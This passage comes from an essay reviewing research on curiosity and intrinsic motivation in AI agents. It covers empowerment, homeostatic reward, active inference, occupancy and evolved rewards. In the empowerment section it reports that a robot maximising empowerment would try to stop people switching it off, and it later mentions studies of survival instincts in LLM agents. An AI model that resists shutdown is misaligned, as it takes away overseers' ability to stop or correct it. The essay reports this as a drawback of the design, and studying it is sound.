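Engländer and colleagues suspect the cause is the training examples, in which a command's output nearly always fits the plan, so the model learns to look for what it expected. They tried three kinds of retraining, and none worked. They also report that the set-ups with the most curiosity perform best on the ordinary tasks, but this holds only for their prompts, not for tools. Telling gpt-oss-120b to investigate every file raised its success on the unmodified Terminal-Bench from 40% to 44.5%, while a dedicated file editor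 made agents better at fixing bugs but less likely to open the solution. All three models are well behind current ones, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

### Revising written hypotheses

Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, built a system that comes much closer to the five conditions. It never changes the language model's weights. What changes is a list of hypotheses in plain English, and three components work on it:

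- The *Statistician* is a language model that predicts what will happen next, given the situation, the action and the current hypotheses.
- The *Scientist* is a language model that proposes new versions of the hypotheses after reading the latest observations.
- The *Experimenter* is a small neural network that acts in the world. In the most successful version, its reward is the Statistician's prediction error.

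The program scores a list of hypotheses by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the Statistician gave to what actually happened. A new list replaces the old one if it scores higher. If it scores lower by d, it still replaces the old one with probability e^(−d), which makes the search less likely to get stuck.

The world was a text game in which water turns a seed into a plant, a plant feeds a small baby herbivore, and a big baby herbivore needs two plants. Levy and colleagues tried several rewards for the Experimenter, and then checked how often the correct outcome was among the Statistician's top three guesses. These are averages over eight runs:

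| Reward for the Experimenter | Picking up an object | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a big herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hypotheses at all | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prediction error | 67% | 74% | 2% | 29% |
| Learning progress | 20% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Learning progress, with events grouped by hand | 71% | 40% | 2% | 8% |

The hypotheses helped a lot with plants but made an easy prediction worse. Learning progress did surprisingly badly, since it is supposed to be a better measure than prediction error. Levy and colleagues found that measuring it event by event was too noisy, and the Experimenter mostly walked around. Grouping similar events helped, as it did for Oudeyer and colleagues' robot.

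The game also suited prediction error unusually well. It has no noisy TV (a source of random input that can't be learned), and its most important events have the longest descriptions, which are the hardest for a language model to predict, so those events earned the most reward. Levy and colleagues don't expect more complex worlds to suit prediction error as well.

To some extent, this counts as an interest that came from the system's own encounters. The Experimenter had never been trained on human text, and it went wherever the language model's predictions failed. The rule about two plants is specific to the game, so the Scientist had to work it out from observations. But when Levy and colleagues changed the wording of the game's descriptions, accuracy on all three kinds of growing fell to zero, because the Scientist had often written down examples instead of general rules. The language model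 was Phi-3-mini, which was small even then, and a better one might well have found the rules.

### Rewarding a change of belief

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, applied a similar idea to real data. Their system gets a dataset and no research question, and goes through these steps:

1. A language model proposes an experiment on the data and a hypothesis about how it will turn out.
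2. The program asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, and counts k yeses.
3. The system writes and runs code to do the experiment.
4. The program shows the model the result, asks another 30 times, and counts m yeses.

The belief before the experiment is (1 + k)/32, where k is the number of times the model says yes. The belief afterwards is (1 + k + m)/62, where m is the number of times it says yes after seeing the result. The system counts a *surprise* if the belief crosses 0.5. For example, if the model says yes 24 times at first, the belief is 0.78. If it says yes only 3 times after seeing the result, the belief drops to 0.45, which is a surprise. If it says yes 9 times, the belief drops to 0.55, which isn't a surprise, even though the model's answers have gone from mostly yes to mostly no.

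The system gets one point for each surprise. It arranges its hypotheses in a tree and spends more time on branches that have produced surprises, but still returns to neglected ones. Agarwal and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets.

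People with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject also judged the results. Of the results that counted as surprising for the model, 67% surprised these people too. When the reward came from simply asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, the figure was only 11–21%.

This is a strong argument for measuring a change of belief rather than asking for an opinion. But the same people also rated how interesting the hypotheses were, and the reward made no real difference to those ratings. The average was 0.73 out of 1 for AutoDiscovery and between 0.73 and 0.76 for the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest is too subjective to measure well. The ratings could also mean that surprise adds little to how interesting a finding is.

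The model's starting beliefs come from human text, so AutoDiscovery measures surprise against what people have written. That is probably why the results it flags as surprising so often surprise people too. Experimental data can still overturn those beliefs, which a language model's opinion can't do by itself.

This works less well where people have written nothing relevant. In a world with made-up physics, the model would have no real basis for its predictions. If it answered yes about half the time, roughly half of all results would count as surprises, however trivial they were.

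The model doesn't retain its findings, either. They stay in the search tree, as Amayuelas and colleagues point out, and the model's weights never change. In a new run on the same data with an empty tree, the same facts would count as surprising again.

### Learning inside the context

An agent's predictions often improve as observations accumulate in its context, which is called *in-context learning*. This is a serious objection to the strict view, because in-context learning arguably counts as changing the model.

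Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the line between the two is thinner than it looks. In a simplified block of a language model, an attention layer reads the context and passes a list of numbers to a second layer, which multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. Call the list a without the context and a + δ with it. Now remove the context, and change the weights by

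ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The new weights turn a into Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ), the same output the old weights produced with the context. So reading a context has the same effect as a small change to the weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to more realistic blocks.

The computer never makes this change, which is only a mathematical equivalent. The change is also different for each word the model processes, so there is no single improved model for the agent to save. But the result makes "the weights are fixed" a weak argument, because a robot that learns by adjusting its weights also follows a fixed rule that turns its whole history into behaviour. Whether something counts as a fixed model depends partly on what you count as part of it.

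The other piece of evidence is about action. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, trained a policy to collect observations that are useful to a frozen in-context learner. The reward for an observation sₜ is

rₜ = Σ [log p(later observation, given everything before it) − log p(the same, with sₜ hidden)]

where the sum runs over all later observations. An observation earns a lot if seeing it makes the rest of the episode easier to predict.

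They tested this in three settings, including the code-breaking game Mastermind. In the normal game, rewarding prediction error worked about as well as the new reward. They then added a colour that secretly turned into a random one whenever the player guessed it. With this change, rewarding prediction error did worse than guessing at random, while the new reward still did well. The colour was in effect a noisy TV, and the system avoided it without any change to the learner's weights.

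However, Elmoznino and colleagues also prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of the learner's predictions can always equal the true information gain in worlds where what happens next depends partly on where you are. Most worlds are like this, unlike Mastermind, where the answer to a guess depends only on the guess and the hidden code. For example, when a robot that knows a house perfectly sees that it is in the kitchen, it can better predict that it will see the hall next, so it gets a reward although it has learned nothing about the house. Their own reward may still be a useful approximation.

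Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can meet the first two conditions, but argue that it doesn't by itself make an agent act in order to learn, and that whatever the agent learns disappears once the observations drop out of the context. They count the work of Elmoznino and colleagues as a step towards the third condition, but only for worlds that the agent's actions don't change. Elmoznino and colleagues also list the limited context as a problem, and add that each new observation brings less improvement as the context grows.

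Ordinary language models also may not learn in context as well as the theory assumes. Elmoznino and colleagues assume an ideal learner that weighs new evidence against what it already believed. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues reported a small check of this with GPT-4o, which initially put its belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan at 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its belief fell to 0.51, about what a learner with no prior opinion would give. Combining the two rounds of answers by formula gave 0.74. This is only one example, but it suggests that human precedent can be surprisingly easy to override, at least while the contrary evidence is in the context.

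The first part of Amayuelas and colleagues' answer is convincing, since most agents choose actions to finish a task rather than to improve their predictions. The part about retention is weaker. WorldLLM meets their fourth condition by writing down hypotheses and putting them back into a context. An ordinary agent would do much the same if it wrote its hypotheses in a file, tested the doubtful ones and reread the file the next day.

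### Who sets the question

According to Amayuelas and colleagues, no current system fully meets the fifth condition. They discuss the AI Scientist, which generates hypotheses and runs experiments, and AlphaEvolve, which improves programs to raise a score. Both do long, impressive work and choose their own subgoals, but people supplied the problem, and it stays fixed. In WorldLLM, people specified the world and therefore the range of possible hypotheses. In SENSEI, the standard of what is interesting was in place before the robot started to explore.

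AutoDiscovery comes closest because nobody gives it a research question, although its prompt includes instructions to be a "curious researcher" and to think of something "creative and interesting". People also chose its datasets. One is about freshwater fish, and every column is there because a biologist thought it was worth measuring. The system can combine the columns in ways nobody has tried, but it can't investigate anything that nobody recorded. The columns therefore limit it much as a behaviour descriptor limits novelty search.

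Doctoral students, too, often get their first problem from a supervisor and their data from someone else's project, and people don't usually conclude that they lack curiosity. But unlike an agent restricted to a supplied dataset, a student who gets bored with the data can go out and measure something new.

Giving an agent a river wouldn't be enough, because the agent would still have to decide what to measure. The fifth condition requires the agent to come up with its own question but includes no standard for judging one question better than another, so an agent that picked its questions at random would arguably meet it.

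## Curious agents that can fail to survive

An animal's needs guide what it investigates. At an unfamiliar river, it may need to know whether the water is safe to drink, but not how many pebbles are on the bank. Several groups of researchers have tried to guide machines in a similar way by building agents that have a drive to explore and can die. Most of these agents live in small simulated worlds, where they lose energy at every step and stop permanently when it runs out.

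A designer could subtract points when an agent dies, but many of these researchers are more ambitious and want a single rule that makes an agent both stay alive and explore.

### Counting what an agent can bring about

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) argue in *Empowerment* that it is generally better to have more options. Their example is that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Empowerment measures those options in bits, by how much an agent's possible actions can influence what it later senses.

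Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. They took the formula from communication theory, where the *channel capacity* of a noisy line is the most information it can reliably carry. Here the line runs from the agent's motors, through the world, to its sensors:

E = max I(A; S′) = max [H(S′) − H(S′|A)]

A is the agent's action and S′ is what it senses afterwards. H(S′) is the uncertainty about what it will sense, and H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the available actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does. If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results.

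Suppose a robot can move one tile north, south, east or west, and senses only its own position. If it drives into a wall, it stays where it is.

| Where the robot is | What its four actions can lead to | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | Four different tiles | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| A corner | Two tiles, or staying put | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| The end of a corridor | One tile, or staying put | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
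| A slippery patch, where every action leads to a random neighbouring tile | Four tiles, but the robot can't choose which | 0 bits |
| Anywhere, switched off | Staying put | 0 bits |

Looking only one step ahead misses a lot, so researchers usually count the places where the agent could be after several steps. In a maze of 10 by 10 tiles, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits on the worst tile, where the agent could end up on any of about 11 tiles, to 5.52 bits on the best, where it could end up on any of about 46.

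The slippery patch has zero empowerment, so an agent that maximises empowerment has no reason to sit in front of static, but it does have a reason to approach things it can manipulate. In another grid world from Salge and colleagues, tiles near a box had higher empowerment if the agent could push the box and see where it went. If the agent could push the box but not see it, the box made no difference.

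An agent can also have influence over something trivial. A keypad that displays any three digits you type offers 1,000 distinguishable results, or about 10 bits, so a robot that planned three key presses ahead to maximize its influence would choose the keypad over any position in the maze.

Empowerment isn't really a form of curiosity, either. Salge and colleagues point out that it wasn't designed for exploration, and that an agent with plenty of options is satisfied however little it knows about the rest of the world. Empowerment can even discourage exploration. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, note that an agent can fail to distinguish a place it hasn't learned about yet from one that is truly random, so it may avoid both.

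A very powerful agent has the opposite problem. If a robot can reach every tile from any other within its planning horizon, its empowerment is the same everywhere, so it has no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An enactivist should like this result, because nothing stands out for a being without limits. But the relevant limits here are on the agent's reach and senses, and an agent can have those without ever being in danger.

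### From zero empowerment to concern

Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment can give an artificial agent values of its own. Their argument has five steps:

1. A precarious being needs energy and materials from its surroundings, so it has to keep its ability to act on the world and sense the results.
2. Empowerment measures this ability. At zero, the agent can do nothing to feed itself, repair itself or regain control, and only outside help can save it.
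3. Zero empowerment therefore marks the point where the agent can no longer maintain itself.
4. Above zero, empowerment comes in degrees. An agent that maximises it can tell better situations from worse ones and move towards the better ones, as adaptivity requires.
5. If the agent's existence is precarious, the differences that empowerment picks out are ones that really matter to the agent.

Empowerment is a better measure than a simple battery gauge because it drops to zero when someone switches the robot off, even if the battery is full. The fourth step of the argument also works for a body that has no intermediate states of damage. For example, an agent on a narrow bridge in a strong wind is either intact or lost, but it can still rate the edge as worse than the middle because a gust at the edge is more likely to end its ability to act.

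The fifth step holds only if the agent's existence is precarious, and maximising empowerment doesn't make it precarious. Guckelsberger and Salge say that an engineer has to specify this precariousness, or it has to emerge from the agent's dependence on its surroundings. They also make their conclusion about "genuine concern" conditional on Froese and Ziemke being right about what concern requires.

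A chess program shows why they need the condition. A checkmated player has no legal moves, so a program that chose its moves to maximise its empowerment would favour moves that avoid checkmate. It would rate a cramped position as bad and a nearly hopeless one as worse. It would therefore have the graded sensitivity to its own possible end that the fourth step describes, but hardly anyone would say that it worries about being checkmated.

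An agent can also have zero empowerment while its self-maintenance continues. A patient under general anaesthetic has no influence on anything they can sense, yet their cells go on repairing themselves. Guckelsberger and Salge accept that switching off an ordinary robot usually does little harm, but add that it will eventually decay if nobody switches it back on. That is true, but the robot would also decay while switched on unless it did something to prevent it.

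So if a robot of this kind had a concern, the concern would come from its precariousness. Empowerment would help the robot select good actions in light of that concern. One drawback, which Guckelsberger and Salge note, is that a robot that maintains its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off.

### Rewarding the return to balance

A more direct way to give an agent needs is to reward it for meeting them. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, each internal variable, such as energy or temperature, has an ideal value called a *set point*. The agent's *drive*, D, measures how far it is from its set points. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives the reward as

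rₜ₊₁ = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

where β is a constant. Suppose the set point for energy is 100, D is the plain distance from it, and β is 1. A meal worth 30 units then earns 30 points for a robot whose energy is at 40. For a robot at 90, the same meal earns −10, because it turns a shortage of 10 into an excess of 20.

The formula has the same form as the one for learning progress, with distance from the set point in place of prediction error. It is also hard to exploit. A robot that starved itself to get a larger reward from its next meal would lose as much reward by getting hungry as it gained by eating. Since later rewards count for less, the result would be a net loss.

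With this reward, what is relevant depends on the agent's state. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents this as an account of how organisms learn to keep themselves alive. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) contrasts it with curiosity and empowerment, on the grounds that internal needs constrain an agent's behavior even when nothing around it is new. An agent with several needs also has to decide which to attend to. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly et al., 2026) studies this with simulated foragers that can suffer from hunger, thirst and suffocation. The foragers all have the same total attention but divide it differently among their signals, and the paper compares how well they survive.

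Rewarding a robot for reaching its set points gives it a kind of relevance, but only for the needs that the designer has listed. Once the robot has reached all its set points, it can get no more reward. In a warm room with a charger, this reward alone would never make it explore outside the room.

### Drifting towards death

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, think an agent would look behind the door if its situation were more like an animal's. Their group includes Joel Lehman, from novelty search, and Daniel Polani, from empowerment. They start from two conditions, which they name after ideas of the philosopher Martin Heidegger:

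- *Being-in-the-world*: the agent's sensors, motors and decision-making are themselves part of the environment, so events there can change or damage them.
- *Being-towards-death*: unless the agent acts to prevent it, it drifts towards states from which it can't recover. A video game that restarts after each death doesn't meet this condition.

An agent in this position has a survival drive because it must keep itself within its limits. It also has an exploratory drive because it must do so for a long time in an unpredictable world. The charger may break or the room may flood, and the agent can't list everything that might go wrong. Its best protection is to have many options, so it should try to increase its empowerment. To do this well, it has to learn how the world, its own body and other agents work. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that such agents might come to look after each other,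 because a reliable partner increases what each can do.

The inference from survival to exploration is weaker than its proponents suggest. An adult barnacle stays glued to one rock for life, and barnacles have done very well. Keeping many options open is one way to survive for a long time, but it helps mainly where the surroundings keep changing and the agent can respond.

Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole. Christov-Moore and colleagues outline a framework for experiments and rely on other people's results for support, one of which partly counts against them. In a world where two agents both had to keep themselves in balance, an agent that could observe its partner's condition helped its partner only when its own drive included the partner's needs. If designers have to write care into the drive, shared vulnerability isn't enough to produce it.

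A fair test would use two agents with the same sensors, the same curiosity reward and the same energy supply. In one, low energy would also damage the network that makes its decisions. Researchers would then move both agents to unfamiliar worlds and see which found more that was useful. If having a stake improves selection, the vulnerable agent should do better, but it could easily do worse because the damage would sometimes leave it without part of its network.

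Some readers of Heidegger would remain unsatisfied even if an agent passed such a test. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) argues that care depends on awareness of one's own death, which makes choices urgent, and that machines can't have it. Christov-Moore and colleagues say they use Heidegger's term as a reminder of a formal property, not as a metaphysical claim. They can therefore build an agent without settling the metaphysics, but its success would leave open whether it is concerned about anything.

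### Curiosity in the service of needs

*Active inference* puts curiosity and needs into one sum. It belongs to the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. On this theory, a living thing persists by staying in the states that are typical for its kind, as a fish stays in water. The theory describes these as states the organism "expects", and an agent built on it treats expected outcomes as preferred ones. It rates a plan by

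value = E[log₂ P(o)] + E[information gain]

where E stands for an average over what might happen and P(o) is the probability that the agent's preferences give to outcome o. Kiverstein and colleagues call the part about preferences instrumental value and the part about information epistemic value. Researchers usually reverse the sign and say that the agent minimises its *expected free energy*.

Suppose a robot can eat from a bowl that certainly contains food, or open a cupboard that contains food half the time. Opening the cupboard settles an even bet, so it gains 1 bit of information. The choice depends on how strongly the robot prefers being fed:

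| Preference for being fed, P(fed) | Value of the bowl | Value of the cupboard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.74 | −1.03 + 1 = −0.03 | Cupboard |
| 0.8 | −0.32 | −1.32 + 1 = −0.32 | Either |
| 0.9 | −0.15 | −1.74 + 1 = −0.74 | Bowl |

This is an appealing way to combine exploration with a stake, because the robot is curious when it is safe enough to explore. However, the model's designer usually sets the threshold for what counts as safe enough.

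Kiverstein and colleagues hope to use active inference to express enactive ideas mathematically. They admit that the free energy principle is too general to do this by itself, since it also applies to two pendulums that hang from the same beam and fall into step. Pendulums can't choose anything, but an agent that minimises *expected* free energy compares possible plans. Kiverstein and colleagues describe a simulated bacterium that does so, switching between swimming ahead and tumbling in search of a new direction, depending on which is worth more at the time. Agents like this look for information mainly where they expect it to help them get what they prefer, whereas a reward for learning progress doesn't steer an agent in that way.

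Enactivists have raised two technical objections:

- Di Paolo and colleagues argue that a system that keeps returning to a steady state forgets its history, whereas living things develop, learn skills and change for good. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that an agent that balances needs against exploration never settles. It moves in and out of temporary patterns, and this leaves room for its history to shape it.
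- Aguilera and colleagues argue that the mathematics holds only if the agent and its environment influence each other symmetrically, whereas a real agent controls the relationship. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that a system can break a model's assumptions for a while and still fit the model on average.

These replies are reasonable but unfinished, because Kiverstein and colleagues know of no models that back them up yet. More important for choosing what to explore, they admit that most active-inference models avoid the relevance problem by giving the agent a limited set of plans in advance. They expect an agent's own habits to narrow the options eventually. They also say that the free energy principle needs enactivism to explain meaning, so they don't claim that the formula creates a stake.

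### Keeping the future varied

Another theory does without preferences altogether. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to keep doing as many different things as possible, for as long as possible. The value of a situation s is

V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(action) + β H(next situation)]

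where the sum runs over all future steps t. H(action) measures how varied the agent's choices are and H(next situation) how unpredictable their results are. The weights α and β set the importance of each, and γ discounts the future.

A dead agent can only stay dead, so it adds nothing to the sum, and no one has to specify a penalty for dying. Suppose α is 1, β is 0 and γ is 0.9, and a living robot gets 2 bits per step when it chooses freely among four moves. If it can do this forever, it gets 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 bits. If it has energy for only three more steps and wanders until its energy runs out, it gets 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.4 bits. If a permanent power supply is three steps away, it can drive straight there instead. It gets nothing on the way, because it has no real choice of moves, but after that it can move freely forever, which is worth 0.9³ × 20 = 14.6 bits. It therefore heads for the power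 supply, even though it gets no separate reward for reaching it.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a simulated arena of four rooms with food in a corner of each. The agent that maximised occupancy visited all four rooms and went almost directly to food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one source, although they had adjusted its random moves so that it survived as long as the first. An agent that moved purely at random died before seeing much of the arena.

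The researchers then made one room slippery, so every move there led to a random neighbouring spot. With β above zero, the agent counts unpredictable results as variety, so the room can attract it much as a noisy screen attracts an agent rewarded for prediction error. The room could also repel the agent, depending on how much weight the agent gave to the future.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared maximum-occupancy, active-inference and empowerment agents in a grid of 5 by 5 cells. Two opposite corners each had a food source, and the agent could find out whether a source was full only by going there. The occupancy agent travelled back and forth between the sources and explored on the way. The active-inference and empowerment agents mostly stayed around one source, because staying close kept them informed about the food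 and in control of their situation.

In this experiment, a rule that did not mention food or danger produced both survival and wide exploration. But the grid contained little to find, and an agent can visit many cells without finding anything worth visiting. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, acknowledge that an occupancy agent in a casino could get stuck forever at a roulette table that offered enough different bets. An agent that acts only to stay in its expected states might similarly shut itself in a dark room with food and water and never come out.

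### A death that a programmer wrote

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote had to assign a value to death before they could run their agents. They set it to 0 for the occupancy agent and gave zero energy a low preference for the active-inference agent. They note that the value assigned to the final state affects how cautious the agent is. The main objection to the whole approach is that when a programmer makes an agent stop at zero energy, its death is one more assigned number, like a point lost in Pong, and the agent would seek death if that number were different.

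Defenders of occupancy can say that their zero isn't arbitrary, because it follows from the agent having only one thing left to do. Moreno-Bote and colleagues also argue that a final state affects behaviour differently from a penalty. An agent with an infinite penalty for dying would stay as far from danger as it could and settle into a fixed routine, whereas an occupancy agent roams widely, but only among states it can survive.

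Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, replies that modelling death as a single quiet state is a choice. A real body falls apart when it dies, and its matter becomes more disordered. An agent that only wanted variety should therefore be drawn to death. Counting only the agent's own actions avoids this, since a dissolved body doesn't act, but Kiefer's point is that the model then needs a line between the agent and its surroundings from the start. Enactivists hold that a living thing has to draw that line itself.

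Enactivists can again reply that a system's organisation is what matters, whatever the origin of its needs. That reply allows an engineered agent to have something at stake, but it doesn't show that these agents do. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote calculated in advance what their agents should do in every combination of position, energy and belief. An agent's policy was therefore complete before its first step, and it remains intact after the agent dies. Eating keeps a marker moving around a grid but does nothing to maintain the policy.

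An agent would be a better candidate for having something at stake if low energy damaged its ability to choose. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* calls this vulnerability, meaning that the agent becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens. Christov-Moore and colleagues list ways to simulate it, such as blurring the agent's sensors, weakening its motors, wiping parts of its memory or deleting connections in its network. An agent like this would have to act to keep itself working. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that what matters is whether the agent could recover by itself. It could therefore be vulnerable even if someone could restore it from a backup, just as people are vulnerable even though doctors can restart hearts.

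It is still an open question whether self-maintenance inside a simulation is real self-maintenance. Enactivists who tie minds to metabolism will say it isn't, just as a simulated fire doesn't burn anything. Those who think self-sustaining habits are enough for a mind could say it is, since a simulated game of chess is still a game of chess.

Watching the agents won't settle this question, and it is even less informative when the agents are language models. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world where models such as GPT-4.1 use 2 units of energy when they move and 1 when they stay put, and die when they run out. Nobody tells them to survive. If one of them looks for food, it may only be imitating characters in human stories.

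### Choosing between two theorems

Suppose an engineer solves all these problems and builds an agent with a real stake in its own survival. That stake still won't help the agent choose between working on a theorem about prime numbers and one about knots, because neither will help it survive.

Homeostatic reward gives both theorems zero. In active inference, their instrumental value is equal, so the agent chooses between them by expected information gain, which is curiosity alone again. Empowerment and occupancy look more promising, because an agent could count the further results each theorem would let it prove, and mathematicians do value theorems that open up a subject. But these measures count every distinguishable result equally, like the numbers on the keypad, so a theorem that led to a million variations on 2 + 2 = 4 would score higher than one that led to ten deep results.

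An agent's need for energy wouldn't help it choose which theorem to start with, though mathematics could still help it survive indirectly. One of the theorems might someday help somebody design a better battery. Number theory seemed useless for most of its history and now protects online payments. An agent that expected to live for centuries would probably benefit from knowing a lot of mathematics.

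Enactivists have a better answer, which is that people have more at stake than their survival. Kiverstein and colleagues note that many human desires come from social and cultural ways of living, and that a habit can sustain itself without benefiting the body. A mathematician who has worked on knots for ten years has a half-finished theory, several students and a reputation, so a theorem about knots matters to this person for reasons unrelated to hunger.

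This account convincingly explains why a theorem can matter to somebody. As a way of choosing what to pursue, it is conservative, because it favours whatever continues the work already under way. It also doesn't help decide whether ten years of work on knots was worthwhile. The same standard would make it worthwhile to continue smoking, which is Kiverstein and colleagues' own example of a self-sustaining habit.

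## Where a drive to explore comes from

A mathematician can stay curious about knots for decades without getting anything useful out of them. But people inherited their curiosity from ancestors who had to find food and avoid predators. If curiosity evolved because it helped those ancestors survive, it may be a product of having something at stake, which makes it an odd substitute for having a stake.

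Psychologists once thought that an animal's curiosity came from its own needs. In Clark Hull's theory, from the 1940s, all behaviour comes either from needs such as hunger or from things the animal has learned to associate with meeting them. A monkey would explore because exploring had led to food before. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reviews the evidence against this. Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work on mechanical puzzles for hours without a reward. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new place instead of eating. Babies explore too soon after birth to have learned that exploring meets their needs. A learned association also fades when food stops following, but the appeal of exploring does not. Singh and colleagues conclude that animals evolved an innate urge to explore.

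### Evolving a reward

Reinforcement learning leaves open where rewards come from, as Singh, Lewis and Barto pointed out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). Their answer was to imitate evolution with a search over possible rewards:

1. The program picks a candidate reward, which is a rule that turns what the agent observes into a number.
2. It puts a new agent in a randomly chosen world, where the agent spends its whole life learning to collect that reward.
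3. It measures the *fitness* of that life, such as the number of meals eaten.
4. It repeats this in many worlds and keeps the reward that led to the highest average fitness.

As a formula, the best reward is

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history of a life spent learning from r, F is its fitness, and E is the average over worlds and lives. One of the candidates is fitness itself, for example one point per meal. The best reward therefore can't do worse than fitness, but it might do better.

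In the 2010 paper's first experiment, the agent lives in a small grid with boxes in two of the four corners. To eat, it has to open a closed box and grab the food on the next step, before it escapes. In one version, there is no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave the agent 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, −0.05 for an ordinary hungry step, and only −0.01 for a hungry step on which it had just opened a box.

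Opening boxes was therefore slightly less unpleasant than doing anything else while hungry. The agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them without finding food, so it had already learned to open them when the food arrived. An agent with the best reward based only on eating mostly waited beside one box and ate less over its lifetime.

The second experiment gives clearer numbers. A simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it without standing on it. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears in one of the other two corridors. The candidate rewards combined a bonus for eating with a bonus for doing something the bird hadn't done lately, and the best combination was

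r = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action it hadn't taken for ten steps earned 0.89, about six times as much as a meal.

| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best combination | 408.7 |

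A bird that wanted only worms ate about one in its life, while a bird that mostly wanted variety ate hundreds. This result depends on the bird's limited model of the world, which predicts from only what it can see now. The bird therefore expects worms where it has found them before and gets stuck. If it remembered which corridors it had just checked, it could find the next worm without wanting variety. Singh and colleagues also included the variety bonus among the candidates because they expected it to help, so the search had only two weights to set.

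Singh and colleagues say that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or poor information. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that a creature that fully understood the world would do best by wanting only as many descendants as possible. We evolved to want food, sex and knowledge because we don't understand the world that well. Singh and colleagues therefore see no sharp line between curiosity and hunger. Eating also only predicts evolutionary success, though more directly than curiosity does.

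### Searching for a curiosity that works everywhere

Alet, Schneider and colleagues later searched for the curiosity rule itself in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020). They built about 52,000 different small programs, each from at most seven parts, such as neural networks, memory buffers and distance measures. They tried half of the programs in a simulated room and scored each by how many different cells the agent visited.

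The best program trains a network to predict the agent's action from its situation, and gives a large reward when the prediction changes a lot from one step to the next. The network is in effect learning to imitate the agent, so this roughly rewards the agent for moving between situations in which it would act differently. Alet and colleagues suspect nobody had proposed the rule because it looked too simple to work.

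They then tested the 16 best programs on two simulated bodies, an ant and a hopper. The programs did about as well as three published curiosity methods, including that of Pathak and colleagues, although each had only two runs. In a separate search, they used a game about landing a spacecraft to find the best way to combine curiosity with the game's score. The winning formula makes the reward almost all curiosity at the start of the agent's life and almost all score at the end.

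The search took about two weeks on a single graphics processor, which is very little computing by current standards. It also couldn't have found a reward for learning progress, because the programs couldn't express one.

If curiosity is a solution found by a search, it should depend on the world and on the purpose of the search. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Merits of Curiosity* with six intrinsic rewards in 135 kinds of maze. Some mazes had rooms that were easy to fall into and hard to leave, some had rooms with many exits, and some had rooms where moves led to random places. They scored the agents on finding every place, learning an accurate map, and spreading their visits evenly.

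The ranking changed a lot with the maze. A reward for visiting rarely seen places was among the best at finding everything when the maze was mostly a straight line, but among the worst when it branched a lot. An agent with this reward may skip an untried exit in favor of one it knows leads somewhere rare. Information gain was usually best for finding places and learning the map, and novelty was best for visiting places evenly. Empowerment did badly throughout because it kept the agents away from places they didn't know.

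But an equal mix of novelty and information gain came close to the best score on every measure in every kind of maze. Mixing the two also worked well for finding a hidden prize. This suggests that a general-purpose curiosity could work, at least for an agent with perfect memory in a maze of about 100 places. However, the three main measures count every place equally, so they don't show whether a curious agent would favour the places that matter.

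### Exploring without a drive

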